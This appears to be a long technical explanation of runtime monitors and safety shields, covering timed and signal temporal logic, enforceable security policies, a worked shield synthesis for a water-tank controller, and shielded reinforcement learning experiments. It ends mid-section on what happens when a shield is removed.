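The formula for the tank's valve rule counts three steps, which matches the rule's three seconds only if the controller takes exactly one step per second. At ten steps per second, the valve has to keep a new setting for 30 steps, and the monitor needs 60 live states instead of six (two settings times 30 possible counts of remaining steps). At 1,000 steps per second, the monitor needs 6,000 live states, and the formula contains 3,000 nested X operators.

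A program can avoid listing all these states by storing the valve setting in one bit and the number of remaining steps in a 12-bit counter. But counting steps only measures time if the steps have a fixed length, and many systems instead record an event whenever something changes. Bauer and colleagues point out that engineers often write XXX *a* when they mean "*a* happens after three time units", although the formula refers to the third event from now, whether that takes a millisecond or an hour.

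A *timed automaton* measures time directly with *clocks*, which are real-valued variables that increase as time passes. A transition can test a clock or reset it to zero. The valve rule needs two states, *open* and *closed*, and one clock. The automaton permits a switch between states only if the clock shows at least 3 seconds, and every switch resets the clock. If the valve opens at 12.0 seconds and closes at 14.2, the clock shows 2.2 and the monitor reports a violation. The automaton is the same size at any sampling rate.

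Timed LTL (TLTL), the logic that Bauer and colleagues use for real-time rules, provides two clocks for each event *a*. One shows the time since the last *a* and the other the time until the next *a*, written last(*a*) and next(*a*) here. If the valve produces an event whenever it opens or closes, the rule is

```
  G(opens → last(closes) ∉ [0, 3))
∧ G(closes → last(opens) ∉ [0, 3))
```

Clocks that refer to the future are harder to handle because their values are not yet known, so the monitor stores the range of values they can still have. Under the rule G(*request* → next(*grant*) ∈ [0, 5]), the range for the next grant is 0 to 5 seconds when a request arrives. Two seconds later it is 0 to 3, and if it becomes empty before a grant arrives, the rule is violated.

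Time ranges can also conflict before any deadline has passed. In one of Bauer and colleagues' examples, a reply must come less than 2 seconds after a first request and more than 1 second after a second request. If the second request arrives 1.2 seconds after the first, the reply would have to come both less than 2 seconds and more than 2.2 seconds after the first request. This is impossible, so the monitor reports the violation as soon as the second request arrives.

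A missing grant produces no event for a monitor to react to, so Grosen and colleagues also give the monitor the current time as input. Their example requires *a* to occur within the first 10 seconds and *b* not to occur in the first 20. If *a* occurs at 3 seconds and some other event at 7, the verdict at 7 seconds is "undecided". At 22 seconds it is "satisfied", even if nothing else has happened. Their method can also compute the minimum time until a verdict is possible, so a program does not have to query the monitor before then.

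They also mention a real rule like the valve rule. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faults killed patients in the 1980s, had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. Grosen and colleagues suggest that monitoring this rule might have saved lives. The machine would also have needed a way to stop the beam when the monitor raised the alarm.

Clocks make the theory harder. The monitor construction needs automata for both the rule and its negation, but for some timed Büchi automata, no timed Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces they reject. An engineer can avoid this problem by writing the rule in a suitable logic with negation and translating both the rule and its negation into automata. Grosen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine for every nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton whether its property is monitorable, but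 they provide an algorithm for a class of deterministic timed automata.

### Margins instead of verdicts

The label "level below 100" is true at 20 liters and at 99.9 liters, although an operator would want to know the difference. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with the measurements themselves and puts time bounds on its operators. For example, G[0,3](*level* < 100) requires the level to stay below 100 for the next three seconds. Besides a true-or-false value, STL gives each formula a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. Its size is the margin:

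| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| *level* < *c* | *c* − *level* |
| *level* > *c* | *level* − *c* |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ in the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ in the interval |

Suppose the controller has to fill the tank to more than 98 liters within three seconds without reaching 100. The formula is F[0,3](*level* > 98) ∧ G[0,3](*level* < 100), and the trace looks like this:

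| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 95 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 98 |
| *level* − 98 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 − *level* | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The largest value in the third row is 0.5, and the smallest in the last row is 1.5. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of these, 0.5. So the rule would still hold if every measurement were off by slightly less than half a liter. If the reading at second 2 were 101 instead, the robustness would be −1.

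The number depends only on the worst moment, so a tank that comes within 1.5 liters of the limit once gets the same value for G(*level* < 100) as one that stays there for an hour. If a formula combines liters and degrees, the engineer has to scale them first, because the minimum would otherwise compare quantities in different units. The valve setting has no natural margin.

Before the three seconds are over, the monitor can't compute the exact robustness, but it can compute the range of values that are still possible. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) presents a way to do this as the measurements arrive. Suppose the sensor can show anything from 0 to 105 liters. After the readings 95 and 96.5, the robustness of G[0,3](*level* < 100) must be between −5 and 3.5. After the reading 98.5, it is between −5 and 1.5, and after the last reading it is exactly 1.5. The rule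 is satisfied if the whole range is above zero and violated if the whole range is below zero, while a range that extends to both sides of zero corresponds to "undecided".

The monitor needs memory proportional to the largest number of measurements that fit into the formula's longest time window. A three-second window contains four measurements at one per second and about 3,000 at 1,000 per second. A single clock is not enough to handle a time window, because any measurement in the window could determine the result. Some formulas without a time limit also need only bounded memory. For G(*level* < 100), the monitor stores only the smallest margin so far.

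Computation time can also become a problem. In *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014), the time per step grew with the square of the window length for some formulas, while the number of nested operators had much less effect. The prototype's overhead was negligible for windows of fewer than 2,000 samples. At 1,000 samples per second, 2,000 samples span two seconds, which is shorter than the three seconds the valve rule needs.

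### Rules about data

All the rules so far use a fixed list of labels or signals. Now imagine a plant with hundreds of valves, where a valve may open only if a supervisor has authorized it in the last ten minutes. In LTL, each combination of supervisor and valve would need its own label, and someone would have to extend the list for every new employee. *First-order* temporal logic uses variables instead:

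```
G ∀v (opens(v) → ∃s ONCE[0, 10 min] authorizes(s, v))
```

Here *v* is any valve, *s* is any supervisor, and ONCE means "at some point in the past", in this case within the last ten minutes.

MonPoly, a tool that David Basin and colleagues presented in 2011 for monitoring usage-control policies, checks rules of this kind. It keeps a table of the values that make each part of the formula true, rather than moving between a fixed set of states. It combines the tables much as a database does, joining two tables for "and", merging them for "or", and removing a column for ∃. It deletes rows that have left the time window.

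Suppose a supervisor authorizes valve 7 at 10:00. When the valve opens at 10:04, the monitor finds a matching row and reports nothing. By the time the valve opens again at 10:12, the row has expired, so the monitor reports a violation and the valve's number.

This works only if the tables are finite. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy "*s* has not authorized *v*", so MonPoly accepts a negation only where another part of the formula limits the values, as *opens(v)* does here. Operators about the future need a deadline, because otherwise the monitor might have to wait forever to fill in a row. A compiled automaton has a fixed size, but the memory these tables need grows with the number of different authorizations in the last ten minutes. It could grow without limit if the rule accepted authorizations of any age.

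## From a monitor to a shield that blocks unsafe actions

Suppose that the tank holds 94 liters and the valve has been closed for a while. The controller opens it just as the inflow reaches its maximum and the outflow stops:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | closed | open | open | open |
| Level at the end of the step | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Monitor | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated |

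Once the valve is open, the controller can no longer avoid a violation. Closing it early would break the valve rule, and leaving it open for three seconds fills the tank to the limit. The controller makes its mistake at step 1, but the monitor reports a violation only at step 3.

A better monitor would not prevent the overflow. A monitor reports "violated" only if every continuation breaks the rules, and at step 1 the outflow could still rise to match the inflow and hold the level at 96 liters. Even a predictive monitor, which ignores physically impossible continuations, would report "undecided". Preventing the overflow requires checking whether the controller can keep the rules no matter how the water flows, which it can't do after opening the valve at 94 liters.

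### Halting a program

Computer security has a theory of which rules one program can enforce on another at run time. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed mechanisms, such as firewalls and operating-system access checks, that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. His *security automata* are much like monitors, except that they check each step before the program carries it out. The program may proceed if the automaton has a transition for the step; otherwise, the mechanism terminates it. One of his examples has two states and forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

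Schneider shows that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. It has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. It also cannot allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might stop before then.

Terminating the program still cannot enforce some safety properties. One such property is a limit on how many seconds anyone can wait for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, termination works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

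The water tank has the same problem as the clock. If a safety mechanism terminates the controller at step 2, the valve stays open and the water keeps rising. Schneider also considers replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, but notes that this isn't possible for every safety property, since an execution can reach a point where no acceptable step is left. A shield for the tank can't halt the water, so it has to keep the tank from reaching such a point.

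### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied mechanisms that can do more than halt a program. They require an enforcement mechanism to be *sound*, meaning everything it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it does not change the effect of executions that obey the rule. A mechanism that can only halt a program meets both requirements for every computable safety property except one that no execution satisfies.

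An *edit automaton* can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own, which lets it enforce some liveness properties. Suppose the rule is that a program that takes any action must eventually write an audit record. The edit automaton holds back every action while reporting to the program that it has been carried out. When the program writes the audit record, the automaton releases the held actions and the record together. If the program never writes the record, no actions take effect, which complies with the rule.

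Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for all reasonable *infinite renewal properties*. For these, an infinite execution is valid if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes are valid, so the automaton can repeatedly release what it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the audit rule. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last one can obey this rule forever, even though some resource is always open after its first action.

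The method depends on simulating the effects of actions it holds back, which is often impossible. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email, where an automaton can't hold the email back and also give the program the reply. Time-dependent actions cause similar trouble. A tank controller's next measurements would show that the valve had not opened, and opening it five seconds late could have quite different consequences. A shield therefore has to decide on each action immediately.

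### Actions and observations

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), explain why some safety properties resist enforcement. They distinguish *controllable* actions, which a mechanism can prevent, from *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request.

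Both rules are safety properties. A mechanism can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed, but it cannot enforce the delivery rule, because the step that breaks it is a clock tick, which the mechanism cannot prevent. In general, a mechanism can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes irreparable at a step the mechanism can prevent. If a finite automaton describes the rule, an algorithm can check this condition, although the problem is PSPACE-complete.

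In the tank, the valve settings are controllable and the water levels are only observable. The overflow in the opening example becomes certain only when the level reaches 100. By this test, no mechanism can enforce the level limit transparently, even if we consider only traces the tank can physically produce.

The solution is to enforce a stronger rule. Schneider points out that any mechanism that enforces a stronger policy also enforces the original one, at the risk of forbidding harmless executions. One such rule is "Do not open the valve above 93 liters." Only an action can break it, and a program can refuse that action. The rule is not fully transparent, since it also forbids openings at 94 liters that would have been harmless. Shield synthesis computes such a rule automatically and makes it no stricter than the environment model requires.

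### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from two automata, a specification automaton and an environment model. The specification automaton's six safe states are the valve monitor's O2, O1 and O0 (open) and C2, C1 and C0 (closed). The number in each name is how many more steps the valve must keep its setting. The environment model has one state for each water level from 0 to 99. At each step, the level rises by zero, one or two liters if the valve is open and falls by zero or one liter if it is closed.

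The construction has four steps.

1. Multiply the two automata. Each state of the product pairs a valve state with a water level, for example (C0, 94). Together with two end states, these pairs make up the 602 states mentioned earlier. One end state is a failure state, for traces that break the specification. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the *paradise state*, is for traces that the environment model rules out, such as a level that jumps by five liters.

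2. Treat the product as a *safety game* between two players. The system chooses actions and the environment chooses observations. The system wins if play never leaves the safe states. The paradise state counts as safe because the shield only has to work in environments that behave as the model describes.

3. Compute the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Start with all safe states and remove every state in which each action could lead outside the set. Each removal can expose other states, so repeat this until nothing changes.

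4. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

Step 3 is a fixed-point computation. Let F be the set of safe states and δ(*g*, *a*, *ℓ*) the state that follows *g* after action *a* and observation *ℓ*:

```
W₀    =  F
Wₖ₊₁  =  F ∩ { g : there is an a such that, for all ℓ, δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ Wₖ }
```

The sets can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so at some point Wₖ₊₁ equals Wₖ. This set is the winning region W. In the notation of fixed-point logic, it is

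```
W  =  νX. F ∩ { g : ∃a ∀ℓ. δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ X }
```

where ν stands for the greatest fixed point, the largest set X that equals the expression after the dot. With suitable bookkeeping, the computation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game.

The order of ∃*a* and ∀*ℓ* matters. In Alshiekh and colleagues' general definition, each round starts with an observation, and the system then picks an action. Their tank diagrams instead pair each action with the level it leads to. The formula above follows the diagrams, so the controller acts first, and its action must work for every level that could follow. If the order were reversed for these pairs, the controller could see the next level before deciding whether to open the valve.

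### Solving the tank

The specification automaton accepts levels from 1 to 99, so F contains those levels in all six valve states, plus the paradise state. Two rounds of removal are enough:

| Valve state | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Winning levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 1 to 95 |
| O1 | 98, 99 | none | 1 to 97 |
| O0 | none | none | 1 to 99 |
| C2 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 99 |
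| C1 | 1 | none | 2 to 99 |
| C0 | none | none | 1 to 99 |

Round 1 removes (O1, 98) because the valve must stay open for one more step, which could raise the level to 100. From (O2, 96), the next level could be 98, which is within the limits, so this state survives round 1. But the next state would then be (O1, 98), which is no longer in the set, so round 2 removes (O2, 96) too. The state (O0, 99) is winning because the valve may close immediately, after which the level can no longer rise. A third round removes nothing.

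In total, only nine states satisfy the rules at the moment but are already lost. They are enough to determine when the valve may switch:

- *Opening.* A valve in C0 that opens at level *L* moves to O2, at a level of up to *L* + 2. The highest winning level in O2 is 95, so *L* can be at most 93. From there, the level can rise to 95, 97 and 99, and then the valve may close.
- *Closing.* A valve in O0 that closes at level *L* moves to C2, at a level as low as *L* − 1. The lowest winning level in C2 is 3, so *L* must be at least 4. From there, the level can fall to 3, 2 and 1, and then the valve may open.

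Alshiekh and colleagues report these limits. Their model uses bands one liter wide, so 93.0 and 93.9 liters fall in the same band. A shield computed strictly from the bands would also block opening at exactly 93 liters, because a level of 93.9 could rise to 99.9.

The complete list of allowed actions also includes rules for leaving the valve as it is:

| Valve state | Open or stay open | Close or stay closed |
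|---|---|---|
| C0 | up to 93 liters | from 2 liters |
| O0 | up to 97 liters | from 4 liters |
| O2, O1 | always | never |
| C2, C1 | never | always |

So the actions the shield allows depend on the valve's history as well as the level. At 95 liters, a closed valve must stay closed, but one that has been open for three seconds may stay open for another second. At 98 liters, the open valve must close. A single threshold would either allow some unsafe actions or block some safe ones.

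### Two kinds of output

In terms of the winning region, a preemptive shield returns *allowed*(*g*) and a post-posed shield returns *output*(*g*, *a*):

```
allowed(g)    =  { a : for all ℓ, δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ W }

output(g, a)  =  a     if a ∈ allowed(g)
                 a'    otherwise, for some fixed a' ∈ allowed(g)
```

If the valve is in C0 at 94 liters, the preemptive shield offers the agent only "close". The post-posed shield lets "close" through and replaces "open" with "close". Each shield then updates its state using the new level and the action the valve carried out. If a post-posed shield used the agent's rejected proposal instead, its state would no longer show how long the valve has held its setting.

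If the agent has only two actions, the shield replaces an unsafe one with the other. The definition permits any safe action as the replacement, so when there are more than two, the shield could choose one that the agent would have ranked last. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list, and chooses one itself only if the whole list is unsafe. A post-posed shield works with an agent whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

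### Why the shield is correct

The proof of correctness assumes that the real environment is an MDP and that the model includes everything this MDP can do. The model may also include things that never happen. The starting state must also be winning. For example, a tank that starts at 1 liter just after the valve has closed could run dry whatever the shield does.

The rest is an induction over the steps of the trace. Suppose the current state is in W. By the fixed-point formula, at least one action leads back into W for every possible observation, so the list of allowed actions is never empty. The agent picks an action from the list, or the post-posed shield substitutes one, and the next state is again in W. Since W contains only safe states, the trace never breaks the specification. The one exception is a trace that enters the paradise state, which means the environment has done something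 the model excludes. From then on, the shield allows every action and no longer guarantees that the specification holds.

The argument makes no assumption about how the agent chooses, so even one that picks actions at random gets the same guarantee.

### Why it blocks no more than necessary

A shield that kept the valve closed until the level dropped to 50 liters would also be safe, so a shield must also avoid blocking actions unnecessarily. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if allowing it would be unsafe in at least one environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far.

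This environment can be constructed from the model by giving equal probability, in each state, to every next step the model allows. Every finite sequence of observations allowed by the model can then occur with some probability. If the shield blocks an action, that action could lead out of the winning region to a state from which the environment can force a violation. Because the specification is a safety property, the violation occurs after finitely many steps, so it has a probability above zero in the constructed environment, whatever the agent does later. A shield that has to be safe in every environment fitting the model must therefore block the action.

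They give both proofs only for preemptive shields and say that the argument for post-posed shields is similar. A post-posed shield replaces exactly the actions that a preemptive one would leave off the list, so it intervenes no more often than necessary. However, the replacement may not be close to the action the agent chose.

An intervention is also "necessary" only relative to the shield's model. Suppose somebody always draws at least half a liter per second from the tank. Opening the valve at 94 liters could then raise the level by at most 4.5 liters, to 98.5, which is safe. The shield still blocks it, because the model allows the outflow to stop. A more precise model would make the shield less restrictive. The shield also treats a violation with a probability of one in a billion like any other, whereas some shields allow a stated level of risk.

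### Earlier shields that correct outputs

Alshiekh and colleagues took the idea of a shield from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a shield for circuits that are too complex to verify or whose source code is unavailable. The shield reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step. Engineers can build it from a small set of critical properties without analyzing the circuit.

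It uses no environment model either, and allows for any sequence of inputs. This works for the valve rule, which concerns only the controller's outputs. If a controller opens the valve and then asks to close it at each of the next three steps, the shield turns *open, close, close, close* into *open, open, open, close*. This doesn't work for the level limits, because the level is an input and without a model it could jump to 100 at any time, so no state would be winning.

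Bloem and colleagues also solve a safety game to find the last moment at which a correction still helps, which may be well before the violation. They focus mainly on what happens after the correction. They illustrate this with a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads may never have green at the same time, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one to the other. In a test, a deliberately inserted bug switches green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield could leave the farm road on green for another step or turn both lights red. If it left the farm road on green, it would have to intervene again at the next step, when the controller would still output green for the highway. The synthesized shield turns both lights red, so the controller's next output is legal.

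A *k-stabilizing* shield generalizes this. After a violation, it may deviate from the circuit's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If a second violation occurs before recovery ends, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer minimizes deviations. The synthesis tool starts with *k* = 1 and increases *k* until it finds a shield.

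For some specifications, no *k* is large enough. Suppose a circuit must follow one of two output patterns forever, and its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a pattern without knowing which one the circuit will follow. If the circuit follows the other, their outputs will differ forever after a single mistake. Solving a kind of game that requires more computation can detect such cases.

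The shield also has to handle uncertainty about which legal output the circuit was supposed to produce. Bloem and colleagues track all the possibilities with a subset construction, which makes synthesis time exponential in the number of specification states in the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield avoids this uncertainty because it continues from the action it has carried out.

In experiments with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, synthesis took 0.1 seconds for a specification with 12 states and three outputs. Synthesis exceeded the one-hour limit for another specification with 12 states but seven outputs, and for two others. Bloem and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice because critical properties are usually few and simple.

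Another test on the arbiter shows a side effect of correcting outputs silently. A faulty arbiter started a data transfer too early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter still behaved as if the transfer had begun and waited for it to finish before starting another. The property held throughout, but the arbiter and the shield were out of sync until the blocked transfer would have ended.

The *k*-stabilizing design assumes that mistakes are rare. Bloem and colleagues mention a variant that restarts the recovery period after each new mistake instead of entering the fail-safe mode. According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), Wu and colleagues criticized *k*-stabilizing shields for failing to handle bursts of errors, and proposed a shield that keeps the deviation as small as possible at each step. Minimizing one step at a time can lead to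 more deviation later. In the traffic light example, both corrections deviate for one step, but only turning both lights red avoids another deviation at the next. The 2019 paper's synthesis method instead optimizes the deviation over a chosen number of steps, and it can also produce the two older kinds of shield.

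## Training and running a learning agent under a shield

The tank's shield prevents overflows whatever the agent does, but the agent still has to learn how to save energy while the shield overrules some of its choices. Many experiments on this use *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. This is the return the agent expects if it takes *a* in *s* and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, the agent moves the estimate toward a target:

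```
target   =  r + γ · (largest Q(s', a') over all actions a')
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + α · (target − Q(s, a))
```

Here *r* is the reward, *s'* is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves.

### One training step

Suppose the agent's top-ranked action is to open the valve in state C0 (closed and free to open) at 94 liters, one liter above the shield's limit.

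With a preemptive shield, the agent receives the current state and a list of allowed actions, here only "close". It picks "close", the valve stays closed, and the agent uses the reward to update the estimate for "close". The estimate for "open" in this state never changes, because the agent never tries it. The maximum in the target should cover only the actions the shield allows in the next state. Otherwise, the target could include the value of an unavailable action. If the agent is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, the list becomes an *action mask*, which sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest.

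With a post-posed shield, the agent proposes "open" and the shield keeps the valve closed. The agent then observes the reward and which action the shield carried out, so it can update "close" as before. Suppose the energy used in this second gives a reward of −2, the best estimate in the next state is −10, and γ is 0.9. The target for "close" is then −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. It is less obvious how to treat "open", which the agent proposed but did not take. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options.

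- *A penalty.* The agent updates "open" as if the reward had been, say, −50. The target is then −59, and the estimate for "open" falls far below the one for "close". The agent learns not to open the valve here without ever causing an overflow. However, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. For instance, the agent may never have proposed "open" in some rarely visited state, so it never received the penalty there.
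- *The plain reward.* The agent uses the target of −11 for "open" too. Both estimates approach the same value, since both proposals have the same effect, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. Its final policy may well propose opening the valve at 94 liters, which does no harm as long as the shield overrules it.

Either option also works if the agent submits a ranked list of actions, which lets it learn more from each step. If it lists three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four estimates at once, one for each listed action and one for the replacement.

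### Why learning still converges

Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in any finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A shield interferes with the agent's actions, so this result may no longer apply.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that it does by treating the shield as part of the environment. Each state of the new MDP is a pair (*s*, *g*) of an original state and a shield state. A preemptive shield removes the forbidden actions from each pair. A post-posed shield keeps them but gives each one the effect of its replacement. If P is the original transition probability, the new one is

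```
P'((s, g), a, (s', g'))  =  P(s, output(g, a), s')   if g' is the shield's next state
                            0                        otherwise
```

The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges under the shield. The policy it finds is the best one the shield permits. The shield does not give a convergence guarantee to an algorithm that lacks one, such as Q-learning with a neural network.

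The argument has two conditions. One applies when no action on the agent's list is safe. The shield may then choose a replacement at random, with probabilities that can depend on the state and the list, but those probabilities must stay the same throughout training. If a robot's shield replaced "north" with "west" for the first thousand episodes and with "south" after that, the same proposal in the same state would have different effects at different times, and no fixed P' could describe them.

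The other condition is that the agent can observe the shield's state. An agent with a fixed policy doesn't need to. A learning agent can also run without observing it, but then the convergence argument doesn't apply.

### Why the water level is not enough

The valve rule shows what goes wrong if the agent sees only the water level. Suppose it proposes "close" at 50 liters:

| Valve state | Valve in the next second | Next level | Next valve state |
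|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | open | 50 to 52 | O1 |
| O1 | open | 50 to 52 | O0 |
| O0 | closed | 49 to 50 | C2 |
| C2 | closed | 49 to 50 | C1 |
| C1 | closed | 49 to 50 | C0 |
| C0 | closed | 49 to 50 | C0 |

An agent that observes only the level records all six cases under the same estimate, Q(50, *close*). The estimate becomes an average weighted by how often the agent reaches 50 liters in each valve state. Those frequencies depend on the agent's policy, so the average shifts when the policy changes.

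The agent can infer part of the missing information from a preemptive shield's list of allowed actions. If the list contains only "open", the valve must be in O2 or O1, and if it contains only "close", the valve must be in C2 or C1. But the list contains both actions in O0 and in C0. If the agent chooses "open" in O0, it can still close the valve a second later, whereas in C0 the same choice commits it to three seconds of inflow.

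Adding the valve state to the agent's input solves the problem but increases the number of possible inputs from 100 to 600. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) similarly extends the agent's state with the state of an automaton for the task. The reward in that paper measures how close the agent is to the next stage of the task, so it also depends on the automaton's state. Without the valve rule, the tank agent would need only the level as input, because the set of safe actions would no longer depend on the past.

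### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks in 2017, and Alshiekh and colleagues replaced one of them, the submarine game Seaquest, with a version of Pac-Man in the 2018 conference paper:

| Task | Learning method | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 2 seconds | faster learning |
| 15×9 grid | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 seconds | depends on list and penalty |
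| Car | deep Q-network | 2 seconds | faster learning, no crashes |
| Seaquest | deep Q-network | not stated | same score, no violations |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 second | same final policy, reached sooner |
| Pac-Man | approximate Q-learning | under 7 seconds | clears the maze from the first episode |

In the grid worlds, a robot has to visit colored regions in a given order without hitting a wall. The smaller grid also contains bombs, on which the robot may not stay for more than two consecutive steps. In that grid, an agent with a post-posed shield, lists of three actions and a penalty for corrected actions learned faster than an unshielded agent. A second unshielded agent, which received a large penalty for unsafe actions, did not learn faster than the first and never reached the reward of the other two.

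The larger grid has a moving opponent that the robot must avoid. This experiment compared lists of one and three actions, each with and without a penalty for corrected actions. Only the agent with three-action lists and no penalty found the best path. In theory, the penalty shouldn't change which path is best, since the agent can always avoid it by proposing a safe action. But the penalty may have discouraged the agent from exploring cells near the opponent or the walls during the 100 training episodes.

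The car drives clockwise around a block, moving three pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. Its *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates Q, takes the car's position and heading as input and rates eight possible directions. The shield needs only information about which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

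In Seaquest, the network's only input is the screen, while the shield reads the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. The submarine must surface before the oxygen runs out, but must not surface while it has plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. Enforcing these rules did not change the score.

For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy use depend on the state, with several local minima, so an agent could settle for a level that was better than its neighbors but not the best overall. They tried Q-learning and SARSA, a variant that computes its target from the next action the agent actually takes. All agents reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes.

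These results are good evidence that shields work with very different learning methods, but weaker evidence that shields speed up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how much their results varied across repeated runs, and they measure progress in episodes. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this measure favors shields when a violation ends the episode, because a shielded agent survives longer, especially early on, and so gets more training steps per episode. They therefore count steps in their own experiments with neural networks, and their shielded agents still earned more reward during training than the unshielded one.

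### Shields compared with penalties and constrained learning

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the safety benefit in more recent experiments. Its agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural networks to choose actions. The shielded agents were safe during and after training, but they learned more slowly than unshielded ones in every environment. The difference was slight except in two tasks that involve crossing a bridge or walking around lava. The best route in those tasks is straight ahead if safety is ignored, and the unshielded agent found it immediately. The shielded agent had to find a longer route, which is a harder problem, so its slower progress doesn't mean that the shield made learning less efficient.

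Penalties alone often don't prevent every violation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent that lost a point whenever it slipped into lava reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* tries to improve on a fixed penalty. The designer sets a limit on the expected violations, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training. In the common *Lagrangian* version, the agent maximizes

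```
return − λ · (violations − limit)
```

and the weight λ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the agent still learns about danger from its own violations. The limit also applies to the average over many episodes, so any single episode may exceed it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compared a shield with both alternatives. The agent drives through a simulated city and has to avoid pedestrians. It chooses among *options*, multi-step actions such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The shield estimates the probability that an option will finish without a violation and makes the agent less likely to choose risky ones. It learns these estimates from experience, before or during the agent's training. Unlike the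 tank's shield, it isn't compiled from a temporal-logic formula and guarantees nothing, but the experiment tests whether it is better to steer an agent away from unsafe choices or to penalize those choices.

On one map, the car has inertia: at each step, there is a 30% chance that it repeats its previous move regardless of what the agent wants. All the agents learned to reach the goal almost optimally, but their violations during training differed greatly. The table gives the reduction that the new shield achieved, averaged over ten runs:

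| Compared with | Shield learned beforehand | Shield learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | 99% | 80% |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Shield that checks one step ahead | 98% | 75% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a shield learned beforehand has already had extra experience. The one-step shield did worse because braking may fail once the car is next to a pedestrian. A tank shield that checked only the next second would have the same problem. On a larger map without inertia, the agent whose shield was learned during training had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, and both solved the task. The agents with the fixed penalty and the one-step shield had few violations there but did not learn to solve the task.

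Ascari and colleagues gave their agents the options in advance, assumed perfect sensors and correct safety rules, and tested the agents on only two maps in one simulator. The advantage over penalties is probably too large to be an accident of tuning, but it could shrink with worse sensors.

There is less evidence on which type of shield is better for training. In the benchmark of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or using *projection*, which changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one. The survey also associates penalties for corrected actions with better convergence, in contrast to the result in the 15×9 grid world, so whether such a penalty helps seems to depend on the task.

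### Taking the shield away

A common objection to shields is that an agent that cannot make mistakes does not learn to avoid them. In the tank example, suppose all estimates start at zero and every reward is negative because heating uses energy. After training with a preemptive shield, the estimate for "close" at 94 liters might be −11, while the estimate for "open" is still zero because the agent never tried it. If someone removes the shield, the agent opens the valve, and the tank may overflow.

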